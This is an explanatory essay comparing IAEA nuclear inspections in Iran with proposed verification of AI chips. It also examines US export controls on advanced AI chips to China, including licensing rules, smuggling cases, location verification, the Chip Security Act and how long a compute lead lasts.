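Inspectors found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites, and they spent years asking for an explanation. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The finding mostly concerned work from the early 2000s. The Board did not conclude that Iran was building a bomb, and it did not immediately refer the matter to the Security Council.

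Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Israeli leaders said they had been preparing the attack for months, so the vote probably did not cause it, though Iranian officials accused the agency of supplying a pretext. In September, Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions through a veto-proof procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

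The strikes wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants, but the inspectors lost track of the uranium. Iran had openly enriched it to 60%, close to the 90% normally used in weapons, and the agency had been measuring it. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency puts the stockpile at 440.9 kg:

440.9 kg × 60% ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

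Inspectors are supposed to verify such material every month, but they have not been able to since June 2025. They also do not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared just before the war. They were due to visit it on the day the strikes began.

In June 2026, after the warring sides had signed a memorandum, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expected to return to Iran (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). By October its head, Rafael Grossi, was telling the UN Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the latest quarter. Four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling"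 and said no technical obstacle prevented a return to the bombed sites.

Iran says it will resume full inspections when conditions permit, but not while the US president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack while the International Atomic Energy Agency refuses to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Iran also fears that others will misuse what inspectors learn. That fear is reasonable, because a precise account of where material is stored would help someone plan an air strike, though Iran also has an obvious motive to hide the uranium.

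### Counting chips instead of plutonium

Several researchers want similar inspections for AI, with advanced chips counted instead of nuclear material. Ansari finds that both have civilian and military uses, are expensive to produce, can be counted, and come from a few suppliers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an international AI agency that would set standards and eventually inspect the largest data centres, with rules to protect trade secrets.

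| Nuclear method | Proposed equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Count and weigh declared material | Count chips by their unique identifiers |
| Seals and cameras | Cameras in data centres and joint monitoring of entrances |
| Check that a plant matches its declared design | Check that a data centre has no hidden rooms for extra chips |
| Satellite images of suspected sites | Satellite and infrared images, which can reveal waste heat |

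Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects. A count of declared chips should therefore be exact, without the 80 kg of uncertainty in Rokkasho's plutonium count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates such counts as highly feasible within a year, and joint monitoring of entrances within two.

Undeclared chips would be the harder problem, as undeclared buildings were in Iraq. Chips give off no radiation that border guards could detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden data centres through inspections, satellite images and the records of companies that supply their specialised parts. A large data centre would be hard to hide because it uses so much electricity, but a small one might be enough to train a powerful model. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second,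 10,000 of them would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Illinois law. If better algorithms halved the computation needed, the same chips could train an equivalent model in 145 days. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to keep lowering its threshold as algorithms improved, unlike the significant quantity for plutonium, which rests on physics and has barely changed in decades.

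### Where the comparison breaks down

Stealing plutonium requires moving it, but a developer can break a limit on training without moving any chips, so inspectors could count every chip in a data centre correctly and still not know what the chips were being used for. The draft treaty would limit the speed of connections between chips so that a data centre could serve customers but not train a large model. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual connection speed, so the limit might have to be very low. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, though those models are small by frontier standards. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model spends much of its training producing answers, as it does when serving customers.

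A finished model is also a file, so a thief can copy its weights without removing the original. Inspectors can detect stolen plutonium by checking whether any is missing, but that method would not reveal a copied model. Although the largest models run to terabytes, which makes copying somewhat easier to notice, inspectors could not count the copies afterwards. They would have to catch a forbidden model during training or rely on the developer's security.

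Civilian use is a bigger obstacle to controlling AI than to controlling fissile material. Power stations such as Bushehr run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, so inspectors have reason to question a country that holds uranium enriched to 60%. Chips offer no equivalent warning sign, since the same model of chip can train a dangerous AI system, run a chatbot or simulate the weather.

Governments that signed an AI treaty could compel their private companies to admit inspectors. Japan's nuclear treaty obligations already apply at Rokkasho, which a private company owns. Having only a few leading AI companies to inspect would help. Inspectors could also protect trade secrets as they do at nuclear plants, where documents too sensitive to leave the site stay there under the seals of both the agency and the government. Ehinger and Johnson's main lesson is that inspection works far better when inspectors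 state their needs before construction. This is relevant to AI because companies are building many of the largest data centres now.

The hardest difference is political, because nuclear safeguards apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that the agency checks only selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, under voluntary offers. The United States and China, the leaders in AI, are two of those five. An AI treaty that inspected them as lightly would miss most of the models that matter, and either country could veto a Security Council response to its own violation.

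Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that the IAEA's many overlapping methods make cheating "detectable in practice". That is largely true of declared sites that inspectors can enter, but Iran has kept them out of its bombed plants for almost 18 months. A developer can train a frontier model in much less time, so AI inspectors who lost access for even three months might return to find a forbidden model already trained. The draft treaty cites a US precedent for closer supervision: the nuclear safety regulator stations two resident inspectors at each power plant.

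Resident inspectors would notice a lockout immediately, but somebody would still have to respond. The nuclear suppliers offer a partial model. Since 1992 they have refused most sales to countries that do not accept full safeguards, though they made an exception for India in 2008. Governments that control the supply of advanced chips could similarly agree in advance to halt deliveries to any country that shut inspectors out, and they would not need a Security Council vote to do so. The threat would deter only countries that still depended on foreign chips, and it would not restrain the suppliers themselves.

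## Export controls on advanced AI chips

The United States already decides which countries may buy the most advanced AI chips, and has used that power mainly to hold back China. It acts under its own export law, without a treaty. American officials write the rules and grant the licences, and since 2022 they have tightened the controls, relaxed them and tightened them again.

### A supply chain with few companies

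Nvidia, based in California, designs most of the chips that companies use to train frontier models. It owns no chip factories, so TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. Ansari names Samsung and Intel as the only other companies making chips of that class in 2023. AI chips also need very fast memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

The factories depend in turn on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which prints the finest patterns. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship one to China. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, instead uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet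 machine, which produced the light but had not yet made a working chip.

The foreign direct product rule covers chips that go from Taiwan to China without touching American soil, which an ordinary export rule would not. It applies US law to a foreign-made chip if the chip is advanced enough and its makers used certain American technology, software or equipment, as nearly every advanced factory does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 rewrote this provision. Officials have since scrapped most of the rest of the 2025 rule, but the provision's worldwide reach has survived.

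### Limits that Nvidia designed around

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first broad controls in October 2022. They restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its chips without reducing their processing speed, and sold these versions to China as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS stopped using connection speed as a criterion, so these chips needed licences too. It also extended its controls on chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less processing power but fast memory, so it is better at running a finished model than at training one.

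The bureau now measures a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For Nvidia's H200:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Nvidia's next generation, called Blackwell, includes the B200, at about 36,000.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced AI chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for trusted countries and buyers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement created confusion about older requirements. Quartz (2026) describes concern that Chinese companies had obtained Blackwell chips without the necessary licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that foreign units of Chinese companies still needed licences,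 as they had before the rule. So for about a year, some sellers may have acted as if this requirement had lapsed.

### January 2026: licences for the H200

Until January 2026, officials began from a presumption that they would refuse a licence to sell China a chip like the H200. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits, while the B200 does not. The exporter must also satisfy several conditions:

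- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- An American laboratory with no financial interest in the deal must test a sample from each shipment, which the laboratory picks itself, to confirm the chip's capabilities.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

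The cap on volume still allows large exports. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send China 500,000. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the rate assumed for the hidden data centre in the nuclear comparison, together they could perform 10^26 operations, the Illinois threshold for a frontier model, in about six days.

The laboratory is more independent than most auditors of AI companies, but it checks the chip's speed, which is the easiest fact in the application to verify. Anyone with the chip can measure its speed, so Nvidia would gain little by lying about it. It is harder to verify who uses the chip after delivery, and the bureau relies largely on the buyer's promises and procedures for that.

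### November 2026: chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A developer can train a model on chips it never owns or imports. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes how ByteDance, TikTok's owner, used a data centre in Norway run by the British company Nscale. The formal customer was ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary, Spring, which accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filing for a US share sale did not mention ByteDance directly.

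It is doubtful whether renting out computing power counts as an export, a question that also arose when the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. The bureau's new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, largely avoids the problem by regulating the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers anywhere need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million:

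12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

ByteDance's 2,000 chips in Norway come to about 72 million, six times the limit. If each B200 performed 10^15 useful operations a second, 330 of them would need almost ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The rule adds together the computing power of data centres that are networked to work as one. A Chinese developer could still rent a little from many unconnected data centres, but it would then have to train across slow links.

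Data centres that already had Chinese customers above the limit must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". The bureau cannot easily retrieve chips already abroad, so it threatens to withhold new ones. It also imposed licence requirements on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An agency does not usually announce that others wrote its rule, and the statement suggests that the White House did not leave the matter to the people who will have to enforce it.

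### Few officers and a reliance on sellers

Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security about $235 million for 2026, up from $191 million the year before. That money has to cover licensing and enforcement for every kind of restricted export, from machine tools to software. The bureau stations roughly a dozen export control officers abroad, and in 2025 only one covered Southeast Asia and Australia, a region many smuggled chips pass through. Officers visit buyers to check whether goods are at the location declared in the paperwork. In 2023 the bureau completed about 1,500 of these end-use checks across all goods and countries.

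An officer also needs the host government's cooperation. Under a policy from October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, the bureau can put the company it wanted to inspect on a list that makes American goods harder to buy. Companies therefore have a reason to press their own governments to let inspectors in, a form of pressure that the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors cannot count on.

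The bureau needs tips as well as visits, because a warehouse worker may know far more about a shipment than an officer who visits once. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

In most sales, the seller's own staff are the first to vet the buyer. Congress has been investigating Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in written testimony that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Senators also questioned him about an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive; he denied giving her confidential information.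 At the hearing on 3 December, he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Whatever investigators conclude, a company that earns money on every chip it sells is poorly placed to judge which large customers are suspicious.

### How many chips reach China illegally

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China in 2025. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They used news reports and other public evidence, but had to estimate how much smuggling had gone unnoticed. The range is too wide to show whether enforcement improved from one year to the next.

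The *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to report in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. If a chip and its share of the server cost $60,000 on the black market, that would be about 17,000 chips, or 67,000 a year at the same rate. This is a minimum for a different year, but it falls well within Grunewald and Fist's range.

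In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, over Nvidia processors that allegedly went to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment gave new urgency to legislation on tracking chips. Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion of servers, more than ten times the bureau's annual budget, and that conspirators sent many on to China. They also allege that the group filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors. These are only allegations, but in a smaller Texas case, a businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

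### What a reply time can prove

An inspector could catch many diversions without travelling if chips could show where they were. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that only it should hold and sends it back. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so half the journey time gives the greatest possible distance:

distance in km ≤ 150 × reply time in milliseconds

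If a server in Singapore gets a signed reply from a chip 4 milliseconds after querying it, the chip is within 600 km. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Using several servers can narrow the area further, since the chip must be within the calculated distance of each one.

A fast reply to the test proves that the chip is near, but a slow one might come from Shenzhen or from a congested network in Singapore. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum and rarely take the straightest path, so even chips in permitted locations look farther away than they are. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).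 That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

A smuggler cannot shorten the reply time by relaying messages, because the relay only adds distance. But someone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer from another machine in a permitted country. A chip that never replies may be in China, in a warehouse or broken, and an inspector would have to find out which. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. The B200s in Norway could have passed every location test while ByteDance used them from China.

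Ansari cites an estimate that the method would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Nvidia already has a system, Fleet Intelligence, that combines reply times with data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that newer cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) also reports this requirement.

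Nvidia gave no starting date and did not say what would happen to a company that refused. The system covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate of the number smuggled in one year. It relies on signed reports, which work only on Blackwell and newer chips and so will not help find older H100s and H200s.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" for detecting diversion. Chipmakers would also have to report possible diversions, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial supporting the bill. An early version of the bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed three acceptable mechanisms (on-site audits, certification by an American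 company that controls the chips, and reply-time checks) and let the secretary approve others.

The Chip Security Act, as passed by a House committee in March 2026, leaves room for weak enforcement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill refers to "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits. Smugglers who know the date of an audit can put dummy servers in place, a risk illustrated by the allegations in the Super Micro case. The bill also limits its first requirement to techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law. This protects companies from impossible demands, but it could also exempt them from better techniques developed a year later.

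The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require its own tracking system abroad makes Foster's account more believable. Government cost is not much of an obstacle either, since the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the extra spending at $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

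On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last committee leader whose approval was needed, agreed to attach the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The House text contained all three acts by 8 December, and *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

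### Hardware controls that work today

Ansari places software-based location checks in the second of four grades of readiness, "near-term". Ansari rates eight of the 20 mechanisms as deployable now, at least in their simplest form.

| Deployable now | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Each company sees only its own customers |
| Software that recognises AI training from its computing patterns | 95% accurate in cooperative settings, but untested against customers who disguise their work |
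| Electricity monitoring | Cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Analysis of customs data | Reveals suspicious trade routes, but not who uses a chip |
| Physical inspection | Needs many staff and cannot be continuous |
| Cloud companies refusing service | Customers can go to another country or buy their own chips |
| Export controls | Depend on very few companies being able to make the chips |
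| Reporting of training above a compute threshold | Developers report their own figures |

Most of these measures are ordinary record-keeping, inspection or law, and none makes the chip itself enforce a limit. Mechanisms that would, such as a meter that counts a chip's operations or a switch that disables it without a valid licence, still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to replace old ones. By then China may make more of its own chips, and Washington could not require a Chinese manufacturer to install the meter.

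### Chinese developers with fewer chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, provides evidence for both sides. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge partly to training with less computing power than the leading closed models. DeepSeek had little to gain by admitting a weakness in its own product, so the admission is good evidence of a real constraint.

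Prices give more recent evidence. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips rose to $2.8 million in November 2026. Nvidia was also making partners abroad reserve 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers. Two weeks later, after the new rule took effect, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reported that rents were falling and that data centres in Asia were trying to rent their chips to Americans. Rising prices in China and falling rents elsewhere are what one would expect if the controls were keeping buyers from the chips they wanted. The higher prices in China also make smuggling more profitable.

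Despite the controls, Chinese companies have released the best models with publicly available weights, and these are only some months behind the leading American ones. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in about two months, not counting earlier experiments. Nvidia designed the H800 to fit the 2022 limits, so DeepSeek's success partly reflects a gap in the first rules. Some of the progress may also come from training on the answers of American models, known as distillation. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of this in February 2026, and restricting chips does little to stop it.

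Nobody can observe how strong Chinese models would be without the controls. Ansari quotes Haydn Belfield, who proposed the international AI agency, as saying the controls have been "mostly successful", but also cites work finding that some Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs. Ansari also summarises a mathematical model by Yoon and colleagues, which suggests that lenient controls encourage evasion while very strict ones push the restricted country to develop its own technology faster. A chip ban reduces supply at once, but the domestic industry it encourages may take years to build.

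### How long a tenfold advantage lasts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the improvement at about sixfold a year. Suppose an American company can use ten times as much computing power as a Chinese one, and trains a model that needs all of it. The Chinese company can match that model once the required amount has fallen tenfold:

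6^t = 10, so t = log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

Even a hundredfold advantage would last only about 31 months, twice as long as a tenfold one. If the Chinese company also doubled its computing power each year, the gap to the original model would shrink by a factor of twelve each year, and the tenfold advantage would last about 11 months.

The calculation gives the time that controls can keep a particular ability out of a rival's reach, not the time until the rival catches up, because the American company also benefits from better methods. If both companies improve their methods at the same rate and the ratio of their computing power stays the same, the Chinese company remains 15 months behind indefinitely. Controls could therefore preserve a lead without stopping any one dangerous ability from spreading.

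The calculation also assumes that efficiency improves regardless of how many chips a company has. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips, so a company short of them may improve more slowly unless others publish their methods. And the calculation omits the computing power that companies need to serve customers. A company with enough chips to train a good model may have too few to let many people, or many AI agents, use it.

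### When the controls cost money or goodwill

In April 2025 the administration required licences for the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell there. Huang met President Trump in July, and within days Nvidia said the government would allow the sales again. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly to get them to use Chinese chips. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 as well, with 25% going to the government, and the January rule followed.

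The national-security case for restricting the H20 changed little between April and July, though there were serious arguments for selling it. Nvidia uses its revenue for research, and Huang argues that the United States is better off if the world's AI runs on American technology. Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips also have less reason to help Huawei, a Chinese chip designer, improve its own. But taking a share of the sales revenue gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. The January rule forbids the testing laboratory from having such an interest.

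Officials have also traded controls for diplomatic concessions. On 29 September 2025 the bureau extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses those companies owned, so that they could no longer buy through subsidiaries. China then used a choke point of its own, announcing new limits on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the bureau suspended its affiliates rule for a year from 10 November, six weeks after introducing it, and China suspended its limits, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

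The rules tightened again in November 2026, while Congress was investigating Nvidia. Even so, Mollman and Feldman report that Trump phoned Huang twice during his brief absence as chief executive, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. The Senate committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. A statutory ban like the one in the AI Overwatch Act would make it harder for a president to reverse course after one meeting, but also harder to offer China a concession in return for limits on its AI.

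### Slowing China and making developers safer

Officials reviewing a chip licence application ask who will use the chips, where and for what. A Chinese company applying for H200s has to explain how it screens its customers and secures its building, but it does not have to test whether its models can help someone make a weapon. American developers face no limit on how many chips they can buy, even if they fail every audit.

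Supporters can reply that slowing China indirectly makes everyone safer by giving American companies time to be careful. A 15-month lead would also weaken Amodei's objection that authoritarian states might get ahead during a pause. But a lead improves safety only if the leading companies use some of it to be careful. Anthropic's six-week delay would use about a tenth of a 15-month lead. A careful American company also worries about its American competitors, which can still buy the same chips under the export rules.

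A control meant to make any developer safer would attach conditions to large supplies of computing power, wherever the developer was based. For example, a chip seller or cloud company could supply a very large cluster only to a developer that had a recent independent audit and adequate protection for its model weights. Parts of such a control already exist, since the January rule requires independent testing and customer screening, and cloud companies can refuse service. The AI Diffusion Rule went further by offering better access to buyers that accepted certain safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, but the administration never enforced it.

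Congress would have to pass a new law to apply such conditions inside the United States, because export law does not cover an ordinary sale from one American company to another. The law would need the same protection against favouritism as a licence to release a model. It would also be slow to affect developers that already own large data centres, because they could keep training on the chips they had until they needed more.
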